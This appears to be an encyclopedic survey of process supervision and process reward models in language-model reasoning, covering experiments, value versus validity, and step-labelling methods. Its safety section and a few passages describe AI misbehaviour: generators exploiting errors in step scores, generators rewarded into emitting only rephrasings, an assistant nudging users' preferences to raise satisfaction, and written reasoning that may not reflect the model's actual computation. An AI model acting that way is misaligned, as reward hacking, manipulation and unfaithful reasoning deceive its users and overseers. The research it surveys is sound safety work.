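# Process supervision: verifying intermediate reasoning steps in language models

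## What is process supervision?

Process supervision trains and checks language models by giving separate feedback on each intermediate step of a written solution. Outcome supervision is cheaper and gives feedback only on the final answer. Researchers developed both methods on mathematics problems, where a model writes its working line by line and a short program can compare the last line with a known answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the spread of step-level feedback since then to computer code, robotics and software agents.

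The two kinds of feedback disagree when a solution reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. Take this problem: a baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest equally into 3 bags. How many rolls go into each bag? A language model writes:

1. 6 × 8 = 46, so the baker has 46 rolls.
2. 46 − 30 = 18, so 18 rolls remain.
3. 18 ÷ 3 = 6, so each bag holds 6 rolls.

The baker has 48 rolls, but step 1 gives 46. Step 2 then calculates 46 − 30 as 18 instead of 16. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 6, is correct.

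Each numbered line here is a step, the unit on which process supervision gives feedback. In longer solutions, a step is usually a line or a paragraph. A prefix is the problem plus all the steps written so far. After step 1, the prefix is the baker's problem plus the statement that 6 × 8 = 46. The generator is the model that writes the solution. Outcome supervision compares the final answer, 6, with the answer key and marks the whole solution correct. Process supervision marks steps 1 and 2 wrong. Step 3 is harder to classify because it follows correctly from step 2 but uses a number that the earlier steps never established.

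People cannot mark millions of solutions by hand, so researchers train a second model, a verifier, to mark them. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final-answer labels to score whole solutions, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step or each prefix of a solution. Most verifiers of either kind are text verifiers, which take only the problem and the written solution as input.

### How a language model writes

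A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It adds each token to the text, then runs again on the longer text to produce the next. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes how the standard design, the transformer, computes each token. The model turns every token in the text so far into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every vector. These vectors are called the model's hidden states.

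Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions. The model computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each position it can draw on, with the weights summing to 1, and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to their weights. When the generator writes the subtraction in step 2, for example, it might give a large weight to the "46" in step 1.

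At the top of the stack the model uses the last hidden state to compute one score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these next-token scores into probabilities. If u(t) is the score of token t, then

P(next token is t) = exp(u(t)) ÷ (the sum of exp(u) over the whole vocabulary).

The system either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Random drawing lets one generator produce a hundred different solutions to the same problem.

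The generator's internal states are its hidden states, attention weights and next-token scores, and they contain far more data than the text. According to Xiao and Zhu, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small open model, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. Its layers therefore output about 100,000 numbers for every token, while the written solution includes only the token.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's hidden states whether a solution is correct. Researchers train it on hidden states collected from many solutions whose correctness they already know. The simplest probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, while the model's own parameters stay frozen.

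Many PRMs end in a layer of the same form as a probe, as Xiao and Zhu describe, but that layer usually sits on a separate language model trained for grading. It receives the hidden states that this model produces as it reads the generator's text, whereas a probe on the generator receives the states the generator produced while writing it. Researchers have therefore built internal-state verifiers, which take the generator's states as input, hoping that they judge unfinished reasoning better than an outside model reading the same words. Researchers disagree about whether they do.

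### What verifiers are for

The simplest use of a verifier is to choose among finished solutions. In best-of-N, the generator writes N solutions to one problem, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Researchers usually compare this method with majority voting, which needs no verifier and returns the most common answer among the solutions. A verifier is worth using here only if it finds correct answers that majority voting misses.

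Verifiers can also guide the search for a solution. The generator proposes several candidates for the next step, the verifier scores the partial solution each would produce, and the search extends those that score well and drops the others. The verifier must therefore score work that has no answer yet, which is harder than grading a finished solution.

In training, the verifier's scores serve as rewards, and reinforcement learning adjusts a generator to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. If a five-step solution fails because of its third step, a reward based on the final answer penalises all five steps alike, while step scores can penalise the third specifically. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reviewed direct comparisons and found that PRMs were often more effective than ORMs for selection and search, provided that reliable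 step scores were available. They found the advantage much less clear in reinforcement learning, partly because generators can learn to exploit errors in the step scores.

### The experiments of 2021 to 2023

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for later work in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They assembled GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 family model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. For each test problem, the first model generated 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. Using this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, about thirty times its size, that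 gave a single answer.

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on outcome labels, which made it an ORM, but it produced a score after every token. It eventually outperformed a verifier that scored only the complete solution. They suspected that scoring every token encourages a verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the answer. They also found that the verifier did slightly better when initialised from the generator's parameters than from the original pretrained model.

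The same experiments showed the method's limits. Accuracy rose as the pool grew to 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse cues. The labels also counted every solution with a right answer as a success, so the baker's solution above would have gone into the training data as a good example.

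In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind studied how much it matters when a model reaches a correct answer through wrong steps. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, and measured two error rates separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

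They trained one generator using only final answers, starting from a model prompted with five worked examples. They trained another to imitate the full human-written solutions in GSM8K, which is process-based training because the target includes every step. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones counted as incorrect, so all three of the baker's steps would count as incorrect. Each system drew 96 solutions per problem and chose an answer by either a plain majority vote or a vote weighted by the verifier's scores.

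| What the generator learned from | How the system chose | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two generators get nearly the same share of final answers right, but the one trained only on final answers makes reasoning errors almost twice as often. One of its solutions, to a problem about how many face masks a man named Tyrion uses in two days, reaches the correct answer of 12 but includes the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

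The table gives much weaker evidence that the PRM is better than the ORM. Annotators checked only 200 problems per system, and the ORM's 4.4% could be as low as 0.6% if both annotators had to object to a step, or as high as 8.3% if one objection was enough. The lowest error rates in the study, 12.7% on answers and 3.4% on reasoning, came from a generator that was first trained to imitate human-written steps and then trained against an ORM's scores. In early trials, choosing after each step instead of among complete solutions raised final-answer error by one to two percentage points.

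Uesato and colleagues suggested that the ORM performed well because it had in effect learned to grade steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a correct step is probably easier for a model than working out the answer in order to check it. They warned against generalising from this result, because wrong steps in school arithmetic seldom lead to a right answer, so the two kinds of label mostly agree.

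Step labels showed a clearer advantage on harder problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared the methods on MATH, a collection of competition problems. A generator built on GPT-4 produced 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Picking the solution that the PRM scored highest gave the right answer to 78.2% of the problems, against 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The paper also released the PRM's training data as PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human judgements on individual steps.

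That comparison is confounded because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. The PRM's training set was weighted towards wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly, whereas the ORM's was an ordinary sample from the generator. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM, instead of human labellers, graded a single pool of solutions. Small verifiers trained on its step grades outperformed those trained on one verdict per solution, at every amount of data.

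One variant of the experiment separates two possible reasons for this. In it, a solution was labeled correct only if the large PRM found no bad step, which excludes cases like the baker's, where wrong reasoning leads to the right answer. Verifiers trained on these stricter labels did better than those trained on answer-checking alone, but worse than those trained on step grades. Such cases therefore explain part of the harm done by outcome labels. The rest plausibly arises because outcome labels don't show where a solution goes wrong.

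The PRM also led on 224 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to have been in the training data, with 72.9% correct against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels than the GSM8K study that found a near-tie, and their experiments do not show which of these made the difference.

All these figures are now out of date as measures of what models can do. In *SCAN* (2025), an open 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a majority vote over eight samples reaches 96.9% on GSM8K and 87.3% on MATH. A PRM trained on PRM800K raises these figures only to 97.0% and 87.6%. Verifiers help more when the generator is weaker. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests six generators on the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues held out. Their average accuracy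 rises from 64.4% with a single attempt to 74.4% when a PRM chooses among several. The weakest generator gains 17.6 points and the strongest gains 4.1. However, a single attempt is an easy baseline to beat, since majority voting would also have improved on it.

### The safety argument

Safety, as well as accuracy, motivated this work. Outcome supervision rewards any method that reaches the right result, including methods that people would reject on inspection. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer because it rewards the model, step by step, for reasoning that people endorse. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes this as an important alignment benefit, since human approval shapes the model's chain of thought, or written working, as well as its answers. Safety measures often make a system perform worse, a loss that researchers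 call an alignment tax. Because process supervision also scored higher on MATH, Lightman and colleagues describe its alignment tax as negative.

Uesato and colleagues make a related argument with an example from outside mathematics. An assistant trained to maximise its users' total reported satisfaction over many conversations could raise that total by nudging users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, so training on the outcome favours nudging. If people instead rate each action on its own merits when it happens, a later change in users' preferences does not raise the earlier action's rating, which removes the incentive to nudge.

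Process supervision requires someone who understands the steps well enough to judge them. Engineers can optimise a computer chip's layout for power use and area without knowing why a given layout works, but giving feedback on each design decision would take detailed expertise. The evidence is also weakest for manipulation, where protection matters most. Manipulation is dangerous because it can improve the measured outcome. In mathematics, a bad step usually spoils the answer, so even outcome supervision encourages decent reasoning, and experiments on word problems therefore provide little evidence about manipulation.

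Process supervision also assumes that the written steps are the model's reasoning. Some evidence supports this. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give answers without any working, its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%, so the written steps must help the model reach the answer. But Uesato and colleagues cautioned that most of the reasoning may take place in the network's internal activations and that the text need not represent it.

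An example that Xiao and Zhu use to show a flaw in ORMs also illustrates this difficulty. To solve 2x + 4 = 10, a model writes that x must be half of 10, which is 5, then that 5 − 2 = 3, and concludes that x = 3. The first step is false as written, but the same arithmetic fits a sound method, which is to halve both sides to get x + 2 = 5 and then subtract 2. A grader that sees only the text cannot determine whether the generator guessed or used the sound method and described it badly. The opposite case, in which a generator writes correct steps that played no part in producing its answer, is worse for the safety argument because process supervision still rewards those steps.

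## What makes an unfinished solution good?

The first step of the baker's solution was wrong, but the solution still reached the right answer. A verifier could reasonably give that step a low score because it is false, or a high score because the solution will reach the right answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers have trained verifiers to predict one or the other and called both kinds process reward models. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for models that judge whether a step is correct, and calls a model that predicts eventual success a value model.

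### Validity, value and progress

A step is valid if it follows correctly from what came before it. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), Lee and Hockenmaier found two versions of this idea in use. Researchers working on factual reasoning usually check whether the earlier statements entail the step, or at least do not contradict it. Those working on mathematics check whether the calculation or inference is correct. A grader can apply either version using only the problem and the written steps.

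Prefix value is the probability that a given generator, continuing from the prefix, reaches the correct answer. For a prefix s, a generator π and a budget of b further tokens,

V(s) = P(final answer is correct, given that π continues from s with at most b more tokens).

Researchers estimate V(s) with rollouts, which are sampled continuations from s to a final answer. The estimate is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, so nobody has to read the steps.

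Progress is the value after a step minus the value before it. In reinforcement learning, this is called the step's advantage. *GenPRM* (2025) instead divides the value after the step by the value before it. This ratio gives more weight to gains on hard problems. A rise from 1/8 to 2/8 and a rise from 6/8 to 7/8 are both gains of 1/8, but the first doubles the value while the second multiplies it by only 1.17.

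### A worked example

If x + 1/x = 3, what is x⁵ + 1/x⁵? The answer is 123. A generator writes:

1. Squaring both sides gives x² + 2 + 1/x² = 9, so x² + 1/x² = 7.
2. Multiplying this by x + 1/x gives x³ + 1/x³ = 7 × 3 = 21.
3. Wait, that product also contains x + 1/x, which is 3. So x³ + 1/x³ = 21 − 3 = 18.
4. Solving x² − 3x + 1 = 0 gives x = (3 + √5)/2 and 1/x = (3 − √5)/2, so I need to expand ((3 + √5)/2)⁵ + ((3 − √5)/2)⁵.

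Suppose that the generator produces eight rollouts from the problem alone and eight more after each step. The counts below are invented.

| Prefix ends with | Is the step valid? | Correct rollouts | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | – | 4 of 8 | 0.500 | – |
| Step 1 | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0.750 | +0.250 |
| Step 2 | No | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Step 3 | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.250 |
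| Step 4 | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0.000 | −0.875 |

Step 2 is false, but it does little harm because the generator usually restores the missing term, as it does in step 3. Step 4 is correct in every detail, but it makes the solution fail. From step 3, the generator could easily have multiplied 7 by 18 and subtracted 3. Instead it starts expanding two fifth powers by hand, and in all eight rollouts it either makes a mistake or runs out of tokens. A verifier trained on validity would flag step 2 and pass step 4, while one trained on value would heavily penalize only step 4.

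Value and progress also lead to different judgments of step 2. After step 2, the value is 0.625, which is higher than before step 1 because the prefix still benefits from step 1. Only the progress score shows that step 2 made things worse.

Step 3 is hard to label as valid or invalid because it corrects a mistake in step 2. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to mark every step after the first mistake as incorrect, which would include steps 3 and 4. A rule against contradicting earlier steps would also reject step 3, since it contradicts step 2 in order to correct it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* instead treats a prefix as valid if it contains no unresolved error, so the prefix is invalid after step 2 and valid again after step 3. Its model estimates the probability that each step breaks a sound prefix and the probability that it repairs a broken one.

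Such disagreements are common in real solutions. Wrong steps seldom led to right answers in school arithmetic, but Lee and Hockenmaier cite a 51.8% rate of invalid reasoning with correct answers on the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH. In *DuaShepherd* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained one model with two output layers, one for correctness and one for the chance of eventual success. On ProcessBench, which tests finding the first wrong step, the correctness layer scored 59.0 out of 100 and the other layer 27.2. When the task was to pick one of 64 finished solutions, the better layer depended on which model had generated them. The correctness layer led by 62.6% to 56.0% with one model and trailed by 80.4% to 82.4% with another. Both layers learned from the same solutions, but the correctness labels came from a model trained on human judgements of steps and the success labels from a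 model trained on rollout results. Label quality may therefore explain part of the gap.

### The point of no return

A solution becomes unrecoverable at the first prefix where value is close to zero and stays there. Eight failed rollouts are weak evidence of this, since a prefix with a true value of 0.15 would produce eight failures in a row about 27% of the time. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang et al., 2026) therefore uses a stricter test. It defines the point of no return as the first step where the 95% upper confidence bound on value is at most 0.15 and remains so at every later step.

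They applied the test to coding agents, which edit software until its tests pass. They took 47 failed runs by an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter model, rebuilt the state of the computer at many points in each run, and restarted the agent from those points about 330 times per run. The step with the largest fall in value came a median of six steps before the point of no return. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss.

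Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read each run and mark the first mistake. At 107 of the 162 steps they marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall, and only seven marks were at the largest fall in the run. A human engineer did little better, since the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten marked steps that were tested. Shen and colleagues treat this as a failure of the labels, which is fair if the labels are meant to decide where to restart an agent. But it does not show that the marked steps were free of mistakes. Step 2 above is an error that barely lowers the chance of success, and someone asked for the first mistake ought to mark it.

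In mathematics too, the first invalid step is often not the point where a solution becomes unlikely to succeed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied failed competition solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They sampled new continuations from the last valid segment before the first error. At least one continuation succeeded in somewhat more than 20% of cases. In the rest, none did, even though the prefix contained no error, so many of these solutions were probably already unlikely to succeed before the first error. However, the labels blur the distinction between a step that is false and a step that ruins the solution, because a segment counted as invalid only if its error prevented a correct final answer.

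### One text, many values

A different generator might easily expand the fifth powers in step 4. The value of the prefix would then be close to 1 instead of 0, even though the step would be no more valid than before. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B reached 60.80% accuracy when it wrote whole solutions, but accuracy fell to 36.16% when the much smaller Gemma-3-1B took over after the first quarter of each solution. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that a partial solution is often worth more to a model that can keep reasoning than to one that must answer immediately.

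An unfinished solution's value can change even when the generator and the prefix stay the same. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Jeon, Cho and colleagues cut failed solutions at various points, added a short instruction, such as a request to try another method, and had the model continue. Inserting the instruction into the model's own text barely changed its success rate, but ending the model's turn and sending the same words as a new user message raised it substantially.

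### Measuring progress with another model

If an unfinished solution's value depends on the generator, a verifier's designers must choose the generator for which it predicts value. The natural choice is the generator in use. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* for adding a second score that measures progress under a different model, which they call the prover.

They prefer progress to value alone because a search can keep only a few partial solutions at a time. In their example, one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but extends a promising prefix, so the result still has a high value. Another step raises the chance by 0.20 but extends a weaker prefix, so the result has a lower value. A search that ranks by value would keep the first step and drop the second, even though only the second improves the chance of success.

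Progress measured under the generator itself is a poor training signal. Standard reinforcement learning from final answers already credits each step, on average, with this progress, so adding it again doesn't change the update's direction. A weak generator also fails from nearly every prefix, so its progress is close to zero whatever step it takes.

A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds from nearly every prefix, so a step that merely restates the question scores the same as a real advance. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded generators with a strong prover's value, the generators learned to produce only rephrasings of the question. A useful prover has to succeed more often after some of the generator's steps than after others, and its ratings of those steps must not conflict too strongly with the generator's own.

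One way to build such a prover is to give the generator K attempts and keep the best. If a checker always recognises a correct answer, the prover's value is

V_K(s) = 1 − (1 − V(s))^K.

Suppose two candidate steps have values of 0.05 and 0.10. With K = 4, these become 0.19 and 0.34, so the gap between them triples. If the values start at 0.3 and 0.5, then with K = 32 both exceed 0.999 and the gap almost disappears. The right K therefore depends on how often the generator already succeeds.

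The experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. The search ranked each candidate by its value under the generator plus its weighted progress under the prover. This search was more than 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions. That comparison changes both the score and the search method, but the search also did better with the combined score than with value alone. For the 2-billion-parameter generator, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. The 27-billion-parameter generator did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself. In reinforcement learning, adding the progress scores raised accuracy by more than 6% over an ORM and needed five to six times fewer samples.

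These results support using progress under a prover to find answers, but they do not show that it measures correct reasoning. Setlur and colleagues say that a generator may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer.

### Continuing or starting again

A high prefix value does not show that the prefix helped, because the generator might do as well without it. Bulut (2026) tested this in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* with 89 MATH problems and two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. This gives 178 problem-model pairs, called cells.

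For each cell, the model wrote one long solution. Bulut cut it at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations from each cut, allowing each 1,024 more tokens of reasoning. The model also attempted the problem from scratch with limits of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The fair comparison for a prefix of t tokens was a fresh attempt with t + 1,024 tokens, because both then used the same total.

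Early results showed the need for this control. With continuations limited to 1,024 tokens, Ministral-3's success rate appeared to jump partway through some solutions, at the point where the remaining work began to fit within the limit. The jump looked like the model reaching its key idea, but when Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens.

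Bulut classed a cell as limited by its prefix if continuations succeeded at least 75% of the time, their success rate was at least 50 percentage points higher than that of the matched fresh start, and a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens succeeded less than 75% of the time. Only one of the 178 cells met all three conditions.

That count may understate how common valuable prefixes are. In 84 cells, neither the continuations nor a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens solved the problem reliably, and in another 43 the continuations succeeded almost from the first token. In 37 of the remaining 51 cells, a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens was enough, which ruled them out. Eight others did not qualify because the success rate reached the threshold only at the last cut, so no later cut could confirm the result.

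Prefixes did save computation. In nine cells where Ministral-3 succeeded from its longest prefix, Bulut could compare continuing with fresh attempts at exactly the same budget. Continuing did better in all nine, by a median of 31 percentage points. Four similar cells lacked an exact match. In 11 of the 13 cells, fresh attempts reached the 75% threshold at the largest budget, so the long prefix had mostly reduced the computation needed to reach an answer that the model could also find from scratch. Bulut chose these cells because continuing had worked, so they do not show that it usually beats restarting. In the coding study, which looked at failed runs, fresh starts did better. With only the remaining budget, they succeeded 39% of the time, against an estimated 26% for continuing.

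The two models also responded differently to larger budgets. Among the newer problems that were not solved almost at once, Ministral-3 solved 0% from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4's share stayed between 10% and 12%. Both models were small and ran in a compressed 4-bit form, and Bulut proposes testing large models trained by reinforcement learning next. Such models might make more progress in a long prefix that a fresh start could not replace.

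Even so, the experiment shows why value depends on more than the text. A score of 0.9 applies to a prefix together with a particular generator and budget, and the score may rise just because less work remains. A text verifier trained on values learns from the generators and budgets in its training data, so it can be wrong about others even if it reads every step correctly. Judging validity doesn't require this information about the generator. If internal states have an advantage over text, it is therefore more likely to appear in predicting value than in judging validity.

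## Where do the labels for individual steps come from?

Some step verifiers learn from final-answer labels alone, but most need a label for every step. Researchers can get these labels by paying people to read the steps, sampling rollouts, asking another language model to judge the steps, or writing solutions with errors in known places. The method determines whether the verifier learns to predict validity, value or a mixture of the two.

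### Human annotators

To build PRM800K, OpenAI showed annotators one solution at a time and asked them to mark each step positive, negative or neutral. An appendix to *Let's Verify Step by Step* defines a neutral step as correct, reasonable in context and easy to check. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the answer. Every other step is negative. OpenAI gave annotators about 30 seconds to check each step and told them to mark it negative if they felt they needed pencil and paper.

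The labels therefore record more than whether a step is valid. The main text of the paper describes neutral steps slightly differently, as subtly misleading or as valid but poor suggestions. By that description, expanding two fifth powers by hand in the x + 1/x example would be neutral. Giving these steps a separate label let the researchers decide later whether to count them as correct.

Annotators knew the correct final answer, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings. They did not see a reference solution, because that might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem.

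In the main phase of the project, annotators stopped at the first negative step. Their labels therefore add only one fact to what outcome supervision provides, the position of the first mistake in a wrong solution. For a correct solution, both methods indicate that every step is right. The stopping rule simplified the comparison with outcome supervision and saved labour, but it left almost no labels for steps after a mistake. An annotator who stopped at the false step 2 of the x + 1/x example would never reach step 3, which corrects it.

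A verifier learns little from obvious errors, so OpenAI sampled many solutions to each problem and sent annotators the wrong ones that its current PRM rated most highly. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. OpenAI repeated this for ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. Only 13.2% of the solutions from this phase end in a correct answer, but 74.1% of the labelled steps are correct, because wrong solutions often begin with correct steps.

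Choosing examples this way is called active learning. To measure its benefit, Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM in place of human annotators. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the highest-rated wrong ones and 20% were the highest-rated of the rest. They estimated that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as it would be under uniform sampling. Retraining the small PRM during the process made the results unstable and gave no further gain.

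Before starting the main phase, annotators had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of a 30-question test. OpenAI mixed further test questions into the work and removed people whose accuracy fell too low. Some errors probably remain, since an annotator could qualify while disagreeing with the researchers on a quarter of the test. Narrow coverage is a bigger limitation, because one GPT-4 generator wrote all 75,000 solutions in the filtered dataset, which covers 12,000 competition problems.

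### Rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with rollouts. A model called the completer produces N rollouts from the prefix that ends with a given step. If c of them reach the correct answer, the step can receive either of two labels:

soft label = c ÷ N

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

The soft label is the usual estimate of prefix value. In the x + 1/x example, the hard labels for steps 1 to 4 are 1, 1, 1 and 0, because 6, 5, 7 and 0 of eight rollouts succeed after those steps. A verifier trained on these labels would learn to accept step 2, which is false, and reject step 4, which is true.

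Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step, so a ten-step solution needed 80. They labelled about 440,000 solutions and judged that this cost much less than human annotation. The completer was Llemma, a 7-billion-parameter model. Other models had written the solutions, so the labels estimate Llemma's chance of success rather than the generator's. Training an internal-state verifier on these labels therefore means using one model's states to predict another model's success.

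To check the labels, Wang and colleagues marked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. With more rollouts, the hard labels matched less often, while the soft labels moved closer to the human ones. The labels were also much worse when the completer had not been trained on the problems it was labelling, so labels for new problems may be less than 86% accurate.

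Extra rollouts can make hard labels less accurate, because a single successful rollout is enough to label a step positive. Suppose the completer recovers from a false step 10% of the time. The probability that at least one of N rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^N, so the false step gets a positive label with probability 0.34 for four rollouts, 0.57 for eight and 0.97 for 32.

Now suppose that a step is valid, but the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 10% of the time. With eight rollouts, this step gets a negative label with probability 0.43. More rollouts would make that less likely, but they can't distinguish the valid step from the false one, because the completer succeeds equally often from both.

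Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing rule but still contain sampling error. A prefix with a true value of 0.5 has a 5/16 (31%) chance of at least three successes in four rollouts, which would give it a label of 0.75 or more. The standard error of a soft label is √(V(1 − V)/N), where V is the true value and N is the number of rollouts. At V = 0.5, it is 0.25 for four rollouts and 0.18 for eight, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts. Progress is noisier because it is the difference between two estimates. With eight rollouts for each and values near 0.5, its standard error is 0.25, twice the drop of 0.125 at step 2 of the example.

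Several later methods try to correct rollout labels. *SCAN* attributes much of the overestimation to completers that fix mistakes in the prefix. It softens the labels of steps shortly before the apparent first error, since the real error may be among them. It also reweights labels by the completer's confidence on the problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also corrects for completers fixing mistakes, then refines the labels repeatedly so that they depend less on a single completer.

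Rollout labels are also used outside mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a PRM for models that write software tests, and labels most steps by their progress relative to the previous prefix. Human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 step labels (10.2%), but they may have corrected fewer because they were revising existing labels instead of labelling the steps from scratch.

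### Searching for the first error

PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first mistake, so an automatic method could save computation by looking only for that mistake. Luo, Liu and colleagues did this with OmegaPRM in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). OmegaPRM takes a solution with a wrong answer, cuts it in the middle and samples k rollouts from the first half. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, it treats the second half as containing the error, and otherwise the first half. It then keeps halving the chosen part until only one step is left.

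For a solution of M steps, this takes roughly k × log₂(M) rollouts instead of k × M, where k is the number of rollouts per check. Luo and colleagues divided each solution into about 16 pieces, ignoring line breaks, and used eight rollouts per check. Searching 16 pieces takes four checks, so the method needs 32 rollouts instead of 128.

The search is reliable only if every prefix that ends before the first error produces a successful rollout and no prefix that includes the error does. The x + 1/x example breaks this condition. A search of its four steps would first test the prefix ending at step 2, find five successful rollouts and move to the second half. It would then test the prefix ending at step 3, find seven successful rollouts and report step 4 as the first error, without flagging step 2.

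Accidental successes also do more damage in a search than in step-by-step labelling, because a single one can send the search permanently into the wrong half. Suppose the third of 16 pieces contains an error, and the completer recovers from it 10% of the time at every later point. The search tests the prefixes of 8, 4, 2 and 3 pieces, with eight rollouts each. It locates the error only if all eight rollouts fail at 8, at 4 and at 3, which happens with probability 0.43³, or about 0.08, even if the test at 2 gives the right result. Labelling every piece separately would put the first negative label in the right place with probability 0.43, assuming that the first two pieces get positive labels.

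Luo and colleagues reduced such errors by first running 32 rollouts on each problem and dropping problems where all or none succeeded. They also stored the rollouts in a tree so that later searches could branch from earlier ones. When choosing which rollout to search next, they favoured short ones that reached a wrong answer from a prefix with a high estimated value. These rollouts resemble the convincing wrong solutions that OpenAI sent to its annotators.

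With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times as many as the 200,000 produced by labelling every step. This comparison does not measure the labels' accuracy. Luo and colleagues trained their PRM on a random sample of 1.5 million labels.

OmegaPRM reportedly raised the accuracy of a Gemini Pro model on the 500 held-out MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. A plain majority vote over 64 solutions already reached 67.2%, and using the PRM to weight the votes added the remaining 2.2 points. Weighting them with a PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points. That comparison gives OmegaPRM an advantage, since PRM800K's annotators labelled solutions from a different generator.

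### Model judges

A language model can also read a solution and mark each step directly. This targets validity and needs no rollouts, but the model's mistakes end up in the labels. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with rollouts and human labels by training 7-billion-parameter verifiers on each. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to label the same 860,000 solutions that they labelled with rollouts, so the comparison between those two methods is fair. The human labels came from PRM800K and covered different solutions.

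In the table, the F1 score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of the accuracy at locating the first error in flawed solutions and the accuracy at accepting correct solutions. Best-of-8 accuracy is an average over seven sets of problems.

| Source of training labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's rollouts | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
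| New rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The verifier trained on human labels was best at finding errors, even though that set of labels was the smallest. In best-of-8 selection, the verifier trained on the new rollouts did slightly better than the others, which makes sense because selection depends on predicting success. But the differences were small, and majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than all four verifiers.

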